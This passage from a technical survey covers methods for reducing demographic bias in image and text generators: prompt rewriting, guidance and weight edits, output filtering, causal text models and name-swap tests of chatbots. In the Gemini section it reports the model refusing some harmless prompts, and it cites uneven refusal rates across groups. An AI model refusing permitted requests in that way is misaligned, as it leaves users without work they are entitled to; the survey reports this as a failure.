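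With faces, the shared part gives the user an additional choice. Replacing only the sensitive part of a man's code with a woman's changes his apparent sex. Replacing the shared part too adds make-up, or a moustache when changing a woman to a man. Methods without a shared part sometimes produced a woman with a moustache when they moved gradually from a man's code to a woman's. Ma and colleagues also swapped the target and sensitive parts at random between images. This changed the FID by 1.07 with CAD-VAE and 1.17 with FADES, so the two preserve image quality about equally well. Neither paper reports how often changing the smiling part alone also changes a person's apparent sex, which would test the separation in the images themselves.

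## Steering prompts and guidance, and filtering outputs

Users of a text-to-image model usually cannot retrain it, and many companies do not release their models' weights. Users can still change the prompt or select among the outputs, and those who have the weights can also intervene while the model generates an image.

### Adding words to the prompt

When a user asks for a photograph of a firefighter, a program can pick "woman" or "man" at random with the target probabilities and add that word to the prompt. This is plug-in generation with words in place of labels. If the model always follows the added word, the shares of women and men in the images match the target.

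OpenAI introduced a correction of this kind for its image generator DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it applied only to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender. A spokesperson told the magazine New Scientist that the system added both "with weights based on the world's population". Users had already guessed something similar from the pictures. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that a researcher entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK".

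For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT expands each request into a detailed prompt. The people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, as a side effect, early rewrites sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to non-human things. A word describing one person could also change how another person looked. When a prompt placed a female violinist beside an Asian guitarist, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but this did not happen when "African" replaced "Asian".

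Leaving the random choice to the image model works badly. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a test in which a model was given the options "male" and "female" and asked to represent them equally, but 71% of its pictures showed men. Balance required a separate program that counted the choices already made. Jiang and colleagues asked the HiDream model for portraits of medical workers and told it to choose at random among 16 combinations of sex, age and race. Its 1,000 pictures covered only five combinations, all of them women. A prompt that did not mention demographics produced three combinations, all young women. All 16 appeared only when a program outside the model chose a combination and named it in the prompt.

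The effect of a general appeal to fairness depends on its wording. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022) tested instructions containing the phrase "irrespective of their gender". Without that phrase, the models returned to drawing mostly women for make-up and mostly men for police officers. For recent models with a built-in system prompt, such as Qwen-Image, *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) proposes FairPro, which has the model look for stereotypes that the system prompt might cause and then rewrite that prompt.

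### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Critics had complained that the feature misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explains that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan says that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical context, should get an accurate picture. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan does not explain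 how the tuning worked, so it is unclear from his account whether the system added words to prompts.

The failure was applying a target for X to requests that had already fixed X. A program can recognise that "a Black teacher" fixes race by looking for words about race. But a historical subject can fix the race of the people shown without any such word, so a rule like the one OpenAI described for DALL·E 2 would miss those requests.

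OpenAI later tested for this error with prompts such as "The founding fathers". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the people's attributes matched expectations in 97% of cases for GPT-4o's image generator and 92% for DALL·E 3. It also gives results for prompts that leave sex and race open:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
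| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| White people, prompts for groups | 81% | 64% |
| One-person prompts that gave both sexes in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |

GPT-4o therefore drew the same sex 20 times in a row for more than half of the one-person prompts. DALL·E 3's 86% share of men also contrasts with the 2023 trial, where the images came from users' own requests and were mostly female. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a newer model, gives no demographic shares.

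### Early methods that work inside the model

Roos and colleagues found that sampler settings alone can shift the shares, but changing these settings does not steer the shares toward a target. Four methods from 2023 and 2024 do, each in a different way.

*Fair Diffusion*, by Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, adds a term to classifier-free guidance:

1. If the prompt names an occupation on a prepared list, the program draws a sex at random with the target probabilities.
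2. At each denoising step, it computes the usual noise predictions and two more, for "female person" and "male person".
3. It subtracts the prediction made with no request from each of these two, which gives a direction for each sex.
4. It adds the direction for the drawn sex and subtracts the other, but only in the parts of the image where the directions are strongest.

*Unified Concept Editing* (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, changes the model's weights once, without training. Each word in the prompt has an embedding c, a list of numbers that represents it. In the *cross-attention* layers, where words influence regions of the picture, the network multiplies c by a matrix W. UCE replaces W with the matrix that minimises

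Σ ‖W·c − v‖² + Σ ‖W·c − W_old·c‖²

where the first sum runs over the words to be corrected and the second over words whose effect should stay the same. For "doctor", v is the old output shifted towards "woman". The program solves for W directly, checks the shares in new pictures and adjusts the shift until they reach the target.

*Balancing Act*, by Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, steers a whole batch of pictures together. While the pictures are still noisy, a small classifier estimates each person's sex from the network's internal features. The method averages these estimates over the batch and adjusts the features to bring the average closer to the target. It cannot correct a single picture, because one picture has no distribution to balance.

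*Concept algebra*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, divides a noise prediction into a part related to sex and a remainder. The differences between predictions for prompts that vary only in sex show which directions belong to the first part. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edited prediction for a nurse is

(I − P) · prediction(nurse) + P · prediction(person of the chosen sex)

where I leaves a prediction unchanged. The nurse's sex then comes from the new prompt and everything else from the old one, provided that the model represents sex separately from other features.

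### EquiSteer

A more recent method, by Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, also removes sex-related directions and then adds back a chosen one, but in the cross-attention outputs. Beforehand, the program compares these outputs for prompts with and without an attribute, which gives a direction for each value, such as "male". To generate a picture, it proceeds as follows:

1. At the first denoising step, it measures how strongly the outputs of one layer point in each of these directions. If any value exceeds a threshold, the prompt has probably specified the attribute, and the program leaves the picture alone.
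2. Otherwise, it draws a target value at random, with equal probabilities.
3. In every cross-attention layer and at every step, it removes the components along all the attribute's directions.
4. It adds the direction of the drawn value, at the strength typical of prompts that name it.

Gaintseva and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. TEI is another method that needs no training and changes the text embeddings.

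| Method | Women among CEOs | Men among nurses | Average distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.0% | 0.7% | 40.3 |
| Fair Diffusion | 45.2% | 16.2% | 16.7 |
| UCE | 2.7% | 0.3% | 40.0 |
| TEI | 38.9% | 3.9% | 16.7 |
| EquiSteer | 48.3% | 43.2% | 5.1 |

UCE's image scores were also far worse than every other method's, so its result may reflect a poor configuration. EquiSteer left the image scores almost unchanged.

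It also worked on two newer models, SDXL and SANA. The table gives the average distance from equal shares, in percentage points. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the attributes have different numbers of categories, from two to five.

| Attribute | SDXL before | SDXL after | SANA before | SANA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 38.1 | 7.5 | 47.3 | 9.7 |
| Race | 17.2 | 4.2 | 17.8 | 3.9 |
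| Age | 27.6 | 11.5 | 38.7 | 6.0 |
| Body type | 31.7 | 22.0 | 39.0 | 23.1 |
| Glasses | 27.0 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The labels come from automatic classifiers. With labels from GPT-4o instead, the reductions were at least as large. Gaintseva and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two people on 600 images.

The threshold in step 1 addresses the kind of mistake Google made with Gemini. With the threshold, more than 99% of the pictures requested as "male" showed men, compared with only about 73% without it. However, the test prompts stated the sex explicitly, so they do not show whether the threshold would work for a historical subject whose sex is only implied. The method is also weaker when a picture contains several people, because it makes one decision for the whole image. On prompts for several people, SANA's distance from equal shares fell by 48%, from 29.5 to 15.5 points.

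### Changes nobody asked for

Correcting for one attribute often changes others. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When UCE and another earlier method changed the man's race, they also changed the house behind him. If men of one race stand in front of poorer houses as a result, the correction has introduced a new stereotype. Park and colleagues' method aims to change the man without changing the house.

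*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports larger effects, measured by human evaluators. Correcting nurses' gender raised the share of elderly nurses from almost none to 33.5%, and correcting firefighters' ethnicity reduced the share of young firefighters from 68.5% to 26.5%. The paper presents these changes as further reductions in bias, but nobody had chosen a target for age.

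Such a change can occur even when the edit distorts nothing. If a model's male nurses are older than its female nurses, drawing more men raises the average age even if each man looks the same as he would have before. This effect alone could hardly explain the change for nurses. If half of them became men and the women's ages stayed the same, about two-thirds of the men would have to be elderly to produce the change. Comparing ages within each sex before and after the correction would separate this effect from distortion.

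Gaintseva and colleagues report image quality and the attributes they set out to change, but their main results do not show whether correcting sex alone also shifts age or race. When they corrected sex, race, age and body type together, all four moved closer to equal shares.

Other recent methods change the prompt's embedding instead of the network's internal outputs. *FairImagen* (2025) removes demographic information from the embedding by projection and adds random noise along demographic directions. More noise made the results fairer, especially when the method corrected gender and race together. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tested embedding edits on FLUX with 100 images per occupation. The uncorrected model had strong gender imbalances for carpenters and judges. One version of the edit made the images more diverse in both gender and race, and they matched the requested occupation about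 as well as before.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) presents SelfDebias, which needs no list of attributes. It automatically finds clusters of similar images and guides generation towards an equal share for each. The target therefore depends on how the images are grouped, as it does in any method that gives every category equal weight.

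### Filtering with unknown source shares

Filtering selects among a generator's outputs without changing the generator. Jiang and colleagues work out how many outputs filtering requires when the user can only send prompts and label the results, and does not know in advance what share of the outputs has each value of the sensitive attribute.

If the shares were known, the user could apply *rejection sampling*. Suppose a generator draws 80% women and 20% men, and the target is 50:50. The target share divided by the source share is 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. The program keeps every man and keeps each woman with probability 0.625/2.5 = 0.25. It therefore keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of the pictures, so each picture returned takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 draws on average.

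The *random demand coupon collector* (RDC) does not need the source shares. It first draws from the target a list of the attributes to return, then generates pictures until it can fill the whole list. For a single picture, it tosses a fair coin and waits for the sex that comes up. A woman takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 draws on average and a man takes 1/0.2 = 5, so the average cost is

0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.125 draws

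compared with 2.5 for rejection sampling. The extra 0.625 is the price of not knowing the source shares, and Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact method without that knowledge can do better for a single output.

RDC is exact because it fixes the list before checking any pictures. How often the generator produces each attribute affects how long the program waits but not which attributes it returns. The only condition is a form of positivity, which requires that every attribute on the list can occur. HiDream generated no men in 1,000 pictures when the prompt didn't specify demographics, so filtering those pictures could not have produced any.

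The disadvantage shrinks when the user wants several pictures, because a picture that does not fit one place on the list may fit another. For two pictures, the list contains two women a quarter of the time, two men a quarter of the time and one of each half the time. These lists take an average of 2.5, 10 and 5.25 draws respectively, so the overall average is 5.75 draws, or 2.875 per picture. For 100 pictures, the average is almost exactly 2.5 draws per picture. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of extra draws RDC needs over the best exact method without known shares grows at most with the square root of the number of pictures, so the extra draws per picture become negligible as that number increases.

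Any exact method needs many draws per output picture when a group is rare. The number of draws is at least the group's target share divided by its source share, so a generator that produces men in 1% of its pictures needs at least 50 draws per output picture to reach a 50:50 target.

### Stopping early

The thresholded version, TA-RDC, allows a small error to reduce the number of draws. After each picture, it calculates α, the probability that a random list from the target could be filled with the pictures generated so far. It stops when it can fill its own list or when −log α falls below a tolerance ε.

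Suppose the user wants two pictures and the generator has produced two women and one man. The program can now fill every list except "man, man", so α = 0.75 and −log α = 0.29. If its own list is "man, man", RDC needs another man, which takes five more draws on average. With ε = 0.3, TA-RDC stops and returns one of the three possible lists at random. Jiang and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the returned attributes and the target never exceeds ε, whatever the source shares are. A capped version stops after a fixed number of draws instead, so it cannot guarantee how closely the returned attributes match the target.

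In a simulation with eight categories, the rarest category made up 3% of the source distribution and 14% of the target. Matching the target exactly would take at least 14/3 ≈ 4.7 draws per output. The early-stopping versions reduced the divergence per output to less than 0.05 with about two draws per output.

### Portraits, group photographs and patients

Jiang and colleagues tested the filters on HiDream, Qwen-Image and Flux. For each model and type of prompt, they generated 1,000 pictures and had GPT-5.5 label them. They simulated the filters by repeatedly drawing from these pictures and returning 50 at a time. The target for portraits was equal shares of the 16 combinations of sex, age and race. For group photographs of three medical workers, the target was equal shares of eight permitted mixtures of people. In both tasks, the prompts named the wanted people. The results below are for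 TA-RDC.

| Task | Model | Draws per returned picture | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Flux | 5.17 | below 0.00013 |
| Portraits | Qwen-Image | 3.06 | below 0.00013 |
| Portraits | HiDream | 3.11 | below 0.00013 |
| Group photographs | HiDream | 11.97 | 0.00082 |

HiDream rarely departed from the portrait prompts, so randomly chosen prompts would have come close to the target without a filter. Filtering helps more with the group photographs, most of which did not match their prompts. About 40% of them showed a different permitted mixture, and the filter could use these to fill other places on the list. Even so, it took about 600 draws to return 50 group photographs.

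In a third task, GPT-5.5 itself generated descriptions of invented patients, each with a US postal code. The target was an equal share of patients from each quarter of a national index of social vulnerability. When the prompt asked for a particular quarter, the postal code matched it only about 35% of the time, and RDC needed 21.4 draws per patient. When the prompt instead named a randomly chosen county and did not mention the index, RDC needed 1.7 draws per patient. Asking for an attribute directly can therefore increase the number of draws that filtering needs if the model cannot reliably produce that attribute.

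### Even counts and random counts

RDC returns pictures whose attributes vary like independent random draws, so a set of 50 does not always contain 25 women. A user who wants one balanced set may prefer to fix the counts, but fixed counts can distort statistics that depend on pairs of pictures. Jiang and colleagues showed this with their face-recognition test on the HiDream portraits. Each portrait is supposed to show a different person, so they counted every match as an error. The error rate was 6.4% for independent draws from the target, 6.1% for the capped filter, and 4.7% when the 16 counts were made as even as possible.

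The face-recognition program mostly confuses people of the same sex, age and race. Among 50 independent draws, 6.25% of pairs match on all three, compared with 4.4% when each combination of sex, age and race appears about equally often. Even counts therefore make the program look more accurate than it is.

### What filtering leaves in place

The filter selects images by label, so labelling errors affect the result. The classifier in the earlier example is right on 95% of women and 90% of men. If the generator draws 80% women, 18% of the pictures labelled as men show women, because women are so much more common in the output. A filter that returns equal numbers of each label therefore returns 58% women. Jiang and colleagues suggest changing the target for the labels to compensate. Here the target would be 40% labelled as women, but calculating it requires the classifier's error rates and the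 true shares of women and men in the generator's output.

Even with perfect labels, filtering changes only the weights in the mixture formula. Within each label, the program selects pictures at random, so P(Y | A=a, X=x) stays the same. Jiang and colleagues did this deliberately, so that pictures of female doctors would have the same distribution as before. If 95% of a generator's male doctors wear suits and 60% of its female doctors do, those percentages stay the same after filtering. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, particularly of women. Filtering by sex would not have made the pictures of women less suggestive, and raising the share of women would have returned more suggestive pictures.

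Filtering changes the overall shares of attributes that differ between groups. When GPT-5.5 received direct requests for a quarter of the vulnerability index, 60% of its unfiltered patients lived in areas with high housing costs relative to income. Filtering on the index reduced this to between 35% and 41%, although the filter did not use housing data. A user who also wants a particular share for housing has to include it in the labels, which multiplies the number of combinations and makes the rarest ones harder to collect.

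## Removing attribute associations from generated text

In text, the sensitive attribute may be part of the request, as when a user asks for a short biography of a woman. It may also belong to a person the text describes, or to the user, whose name a chatbot may have stored. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) mentions a request that involves two people, in which a user called Lakisha writes a reference letter for Emily and the chatbot's answer affects them both.

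Text often conveys sensitive attributes without stating them. Deleting the word "woman" from a prompt may leave "she", a first name or a mention of the women's football team. A model can also infer attributes from dialect.

Text also consists of discrete tokens, so training with a penalty on generated words requires an approximation. With images, the effect of making a pixel slightly darker can be used to work out how to adjust the network, but a sampled word can't change slightly from "nurse" towards "surgeon". Methods that only change how much each training example counts avoid this problem, as DoubleGen did with product reviews. DR-Diff avoided it by representing online comments as lists of numbers.

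### A hidden confounder with few labels

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, applied a structural causal model to both writing new text and rewriting existing text. One of their examples is a generator of reviews with a requested sentiment. Sentiment may be associated with the popularity of a restaurant or the customer's tastes, which nobody recorded. Hu and Li represent these influences by a latent code Z, which the model infers from each text. A recorded attribute X, such as the type of business, serves as a partial label for Z, and only a few examples have one. The model is

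P(Y, A, X, Z) = P(Y | A, Z) · P(A | Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Z)

To write a positive review, the program draws Z from its distribution over all training reviews, positive and negative, and generates text from Z and "positive". This is the mixture formula for the counterfactual distribution with Z in place of X. To rewrite a review, the program infers Z from the original and generates text from Z and the new sentiment.

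The model is a variational autoencoder whose decoder receives both Z and A. But a text already reveals its own sentiment, so the encoder can store the sentiment in Z and the decoder can ignore A. To prevent this, Hu and Li have the model rewrite training texts with the opposite attribute and add three terms to the loss:

- A classifier should find the new attribute in the rewritten text.
- The encoder should infer the same Z from the rewritten text as from the original.
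- If the example has a label for X, the new Z should still predict it.

For the classifier term, the program replaces each sampled word with a weighted blend of possible words, so training can adjust the weights gradually.

Hu and Li tested the method on data with strong associations. In their selection of Yelp reviews, 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. Fewer than 2% of the 510,000 training reviews had a label for the type of business, and only about 1,000 of the labeled reviews went against the pattern. In a set of online biographies, where the requested attribute was gender, 95% of the people had an occupation associated with their gender, such as nurse or dietitian for women. The association score in the table is the percentage of outputs in which the type of business or occupation matches the requested attribute according to the pattern in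 the training data, so 50% means no association.

| Model | Yelp: control accuracy | Yelp: association | Biographies: control accuracy | Biographies: association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| Conditional model given A and X | 80.3% | 78.9% | 93.3% | 72.3% |
| Causal model, classifier term only | 91.1% | 89.2% | 97.3% | 70.1% |
| Full causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.2% | 62.4% |

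With the classifier term alone, the association in the Yelp reviews became stronger. The classifier had been trained on the same biased reviews, so the model could satisfy the classifier term by writing about restaurants whenever it was asked for a positive review. The other two terms made this harder.

The classifier that labelled business type was right on 85% of real reviews. If it was equally accurate on generated reviews, the ordinary model's true score would be about 91%, almost exactly the association in the training data, and the full model's would be 64%. The classifier was probably more accurate on generated reviews, because at 85% accuracy it could not have produced the 89.2% in the third row. The full model's true score would then be between 60% and 64%. Human raters who labelled 100 sentences per model found 56% on Yelp and 60% on the biographies. The biographies also became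 less natural, with perplexity under a separate language model rising from 17.0 to 32.0.

When rewriting Yelp reviews, the full model changed the sentiment in 77.0% of cases. Two earlier methods, which often returned the sentence unchanged, succeeded in 44.1% and 35.3% of cases. The association score was 61.4%.

These experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, texts of at most 20 tokens and binary attributes. Hu and Li suggested using inverse propensity weighting to correct larger pretrained models, an idea that FAST and DoubleGen later tested in some form.

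In *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) applied causal reasoning to the classifiers that developers use to steer language models away from toxic text. If "gay" often appears in abusive posts, a classifier may treat the word as toxic, and a model steered by that classifier stops mentioning gay people. Madhavan and Wadhawan instead score a word by how much the estimated toxicity of a sentence falls, on average, when a likely alternative replaces the word. With a simple logistic classifier, this lowered the score for "gay" from 0.47 to 0.17 and the score for "Black" from 0.30 to 0.11. But three small neural networks had given "Black" a score of zero, and the new method raised it to between 0.06 and 0.10. The experiments measured only the scores and did not test whether a model steered by them would write about these groups more often.

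### When the context competes with the request

Many text generators receive a request and a longer context, such as a news article that needs a headline. Developers often express the request as a *control code*, a word such as "short" placed before the article. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) shows that a generator may partly ignore the code if the context also predicts the attribute that the code specifies.

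In the news data, a classifier that read only the article could predict whether its headline was short or long with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Articles on niche topics, for example, tended to have short headlines. A generator trained on these data learned to base headline length partly on the article. It produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when that length matched the original headline's, but only 64.1% of the time when it did not.

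The same could happen with a sensitive attribute. Suppose the reference letters in a training set stress kindness for women and achievement for men. A user who asks for a letter about a woman's achievements may get one that shifts to her kindness.

One remedy that Chai and colleagues tried is to resample the training data by inverse propensity, with the context in place of X. The other is *feedback-aware self-training*, or FAST:

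1. Train a generator with control codes in the usual way.
2. For each training context, have it write a version for every code other than the original one.
3. Use a classifier to discard the versions that do not have the requested attribute.
4. Add the remaining versions to the original data and train again.

After step 4, most contexts appear with several attributes, so the attribute is harder to predict from the context. Besides the headlines, Chai and colleagues tested sentences from summaries of peer reviews, with nine possible purposes, and search advertisements, with nine possible selling strategies.

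| | Headlines | Review summaries | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribute predicted from the context** | | | |
| Original training data | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Resampled | 52% | 18% | 11% |
| FAST | 59% | 15% | 24% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| **Outputs with the requested attribute** | | | |
| Original training data | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampled | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
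| FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Resampling removed more of the association from the headlines and advertisements, but FAST gave better control over all three kinds of text. Resampling repeats rare examples, which a large network can memorise, and some examples look rare only because their labels are wrong. Weighting also has limited effect on a generator that receives both the context and the attribute. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines without repeats, the weighted sample gave 74.2% control, compared with 71.9% for a random sample of the same size.

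The filter in step 3 discarded between 25% and 40% of the generated texts, and leaving it out lowered control by 7 to 12 percentage points. The filter does not have to be very accurate, because a much simpler classifier still gave 86.1% control on the review summaries and 76.6% on the advertisements. Five professional judges confirmed a smaller gain on the advertisements, from 52.1% to 58.4%.

FAST assumes that every attribute suits every context. Chai and colleagues warn that a sentence about the authors' rebuttal may be untrue if a paper's reviews don't mention one. The method could likewise invent achievements if applied to the reference letters. Because the uncorrected generator produces the new examples, any stereotype the filter does not check for can pass into the second round of training.

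### Sentiment after a word is swapped

A different approach is to change one sensitive word in the prompt, generate many continuations of each version and compare them. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2019) compared their sentiment. GPT-2's continuations were more positive when the prompt described "my friend" as a baker than when it described the friend as an accountant.

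A sentiment classifier gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1. For any threshold τ, one can compare the shares of continuations that score above it. Averaging the difference over all thresholds gives the Wasserstein distance:

W = average over τ of |P(score > τ, baker) − P(score > τ, accountant)|

The distance W between the baker and the accountant was 0.13. Huang and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for each kind of sensitive word, filled them with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names, and generated 1,000 continuations of each completed opening. Their *individual* measure averages W over all pairs of words within the same opening. Their *group* measure pools each group's continuations across openings and compares them with the continuations for all groups combined.

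Suppose every continuation of one opening scores 0.7 if it is about a baker and 0.5 if it is about an accountant, and these scores are reversed for another opening. The individual measure is 0.2, but the group measure is zero because the differences cancel. A user who writes only one of these openings would still get unequal treatment.

To reduce the distance, Huang and colleagues continued training the network with a penalty. For a passage that contains "baker", the program substitutes another occupation and compares the network's internal features after the two words. This takes much less computation than generating and scoring thousands of texts at each training step. One version of the penalty makes the features similar. The other first passes them through a small sentiment classifier, so in principle the two occupations can still differ in everything except sentiment.

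Both versions lowered the individual and group measures. Human annotators scored 50 continuations per prompt for the sentiment version. The distance between their scores for designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and between their scores for Libya and Iceland from 0.291 to 0.155.

Part of this improvement came with a loss of relevance. A model that ignores the occupation gets a perfect score on both measures. The table shows how often continuations from the models trained on news or Wikipedia mentioned the occupation in the prompt.

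| Model | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.9% | 24.3% |
| Sentiment penalty, weak | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| Sentiment penalty, strong | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Feature penalty, strong | 1.8% | 3.9% |

Perplexity, a standard measure of quality, barely changed, so it would not have revealed the loss of relevance. Huang and colleagues found that the sentiment version kept more relevance than the feature version at a similar level of fairness. But their results do not distinguish equal treatment of bakers and accountants from text that is less about either job.

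### Swapping the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied how ChatGPT treats its users, which they call *first-person fairness*. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, mostly because a memory feature had stored it. They took about 1.1 million English prompts, grouped many of them into 66 common tasks, and tested six models as follows:

1. Take the first message of a real chat.
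2. Generate one response for a user with a typically female name and another for a user with a typically male name.
3. Show both to GPT-4o without the names. Ask whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
4. Subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of actual ones.

Hiding the names from GPT-4o was important because, when shown who had received which response, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers swapped the two names.

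The subtraction removes chance differences. One user asked for "ECE" projects, an abbreviation that can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will show education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter the opposite, for a net rate of zero. If it picks education for 60% of women and 40% of men, the rates are 36% and 16%. The net rate is 20%, exactly the difference between the two shares. (The real prompt asked for five projects. Changing "5" to "some" made the difference between the names disappear.)

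For random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Many chats offer little opportunity for stereotyping, so the rates for individual tasks are more informative. Story writing had the highest rate, at more than 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. There were no significant differences in the quality of the answers. Names stored in memory had about twice the effect of names in a user-written profile.

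Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, on tasks chosen because they had shown bias. Stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards. Before this stage, when a user named Melissa asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini answered with a ratio of adults to infants, and when a user named Anthony asked, it answered with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both of them that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The comparison does not show which part of this training was responsible.

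The reliability of these rates depends on the grader. On a sample of public chats, GPT-4o's gender ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. For comparisons with white-sounding names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. The paper concludes that graders from other companies were not substantially better, but it reports a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names with Llama 3.1 405B. The low rates of racial stereotypes are therefore less certain than the gender results.

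### Tests on newer models

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the name-swap test has become part of the company's standard evaluations. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes the current version, in which the user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and, after the model replies, asks for something like a fairytale. OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a high rate of bias, and divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

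This design makes small differences easier to detect, but it also favours newer models, because prompts that brought out GPT-4o mini's stereotypes may not bring out those of its successors. The factor of ten reflects how much harder the prompts are than normal traffic, and that ratio may differ between models. The test also covers only male and female names and still uses GPT-4o as the grader.

Other developers publish less information of this kind. Vladimirova and colleagues note that the GPT-5 report includes a multiple-choice bias benchmark, while DeepSeek's report on its third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias. Independent tests of recent models, such as AP-Bench, mostly examine the people a model invents rather than how it treats its users. Vladimirova et al. also cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that refusal rates and styles differ with the gender,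 nationality, religion and sexual orientation mentioned in a request.

### What else a name conveys

Name-swap tests follow earlier experiments in social science. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that job applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A common objection is that a name also suggests age, social class, religion and region. If the female names in a test were popular in the 1990s and the male names in the 1960s, a difference in the answers may be due to implied age rather than gender.

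Averaging over many names cancels the peculiarities of single names. Eloundou and colleagues used 30 names for the main gender comparison and 320 for comparisons involving race, and they compared women only with women when testing for race. Averaging does not remove a difference in age or class that runs through a whole group, though testers could reduce age differences by matching names by birth year. They could also swap names within a group to see how much the answers vary when the group stays the same.

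It may not matter to a user called Lakisha whether the model has inferred her race or her class from her name, because she gets the answers that the name produces in either case. The test correctly measures the name's effect on the answers, much as Weinberger argues that experiments with job applications manipulate a signal of race. But a developer who wants to correct the model needs to know which inference to correct.

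A model can also appear fair because it can't reliably infer the sensitive attribute. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes most often for white-sounding names and least often for Asian-sounding ones. The model may treat Asian women and men more equally, or it may be worse at telling their sex from their names. Asking it to guess a person's sex from each name would help distinguish these explanations.

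### Differences that users may want

A difference in outputs between groups of users is not always a fault. GPT-4o mini used female pronouns for the main character of its stories slightly more often when the user had a female name, which some users may like and others may not. It also recommended Asian restaurants more often to users with Asian-sounding names, and the grader counted some of these recommendations as harmful stereotypes.

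Eloundou and colleagues respond by separating harmful differences from other differences, and give arguments for and against the latter. Adapting to likely preferences could make answers more useful on average. But a name is an unreliable guide to a person's background, and an even less reliable guide to their food preferences. A chatbot can ask about food or use a preference the user has stated, so it loses little by ignoring the name. The case for adapting is stronger when the name is part of the task, as in filling out a form.

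The opposite error is treating the absence of differences as the goal. A chatbot that never responds has no name bias, as noted in the paper. Huang and colleagues' models have a milder form of this problem because they stopped mentioning the occupation.

A name swap also changes only the name, although people from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as less educated or less proficient in English. A model could pass every name-swap test and still do this. Testers can keep the name fixed and rewrite the question in another dialect or with mistakes typical of language learners, but they then have to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

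## Changing the sensitive attribute in one given image

Changing the sex of the person in a photograph is harder than swapping a name in a text, because a program has to produce a second photograph in which everything that depends on sex changes and everything else stays the same. Researchers use these pairs of images to test other systems, such as face classifiers and programs that analyze X-rays.

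### Abduction, action and prediction

The computation follows the three steps that Kusner and colleagues used for predictions about people. Suppose a photograph shows a man with hair 14 cm long, and the causal model contains the invented equation

hair length = 10 + 20 · S + U

where S is 0 for men and 1 for women. U stands for everything else that affects hair length, and its values lie symmetrically around zero.

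1. *Abduction* infers the background factors from the photograph. Here U = 14 − 10 = 4.
2. *Action* sets the attribute to its new value, S = 1.
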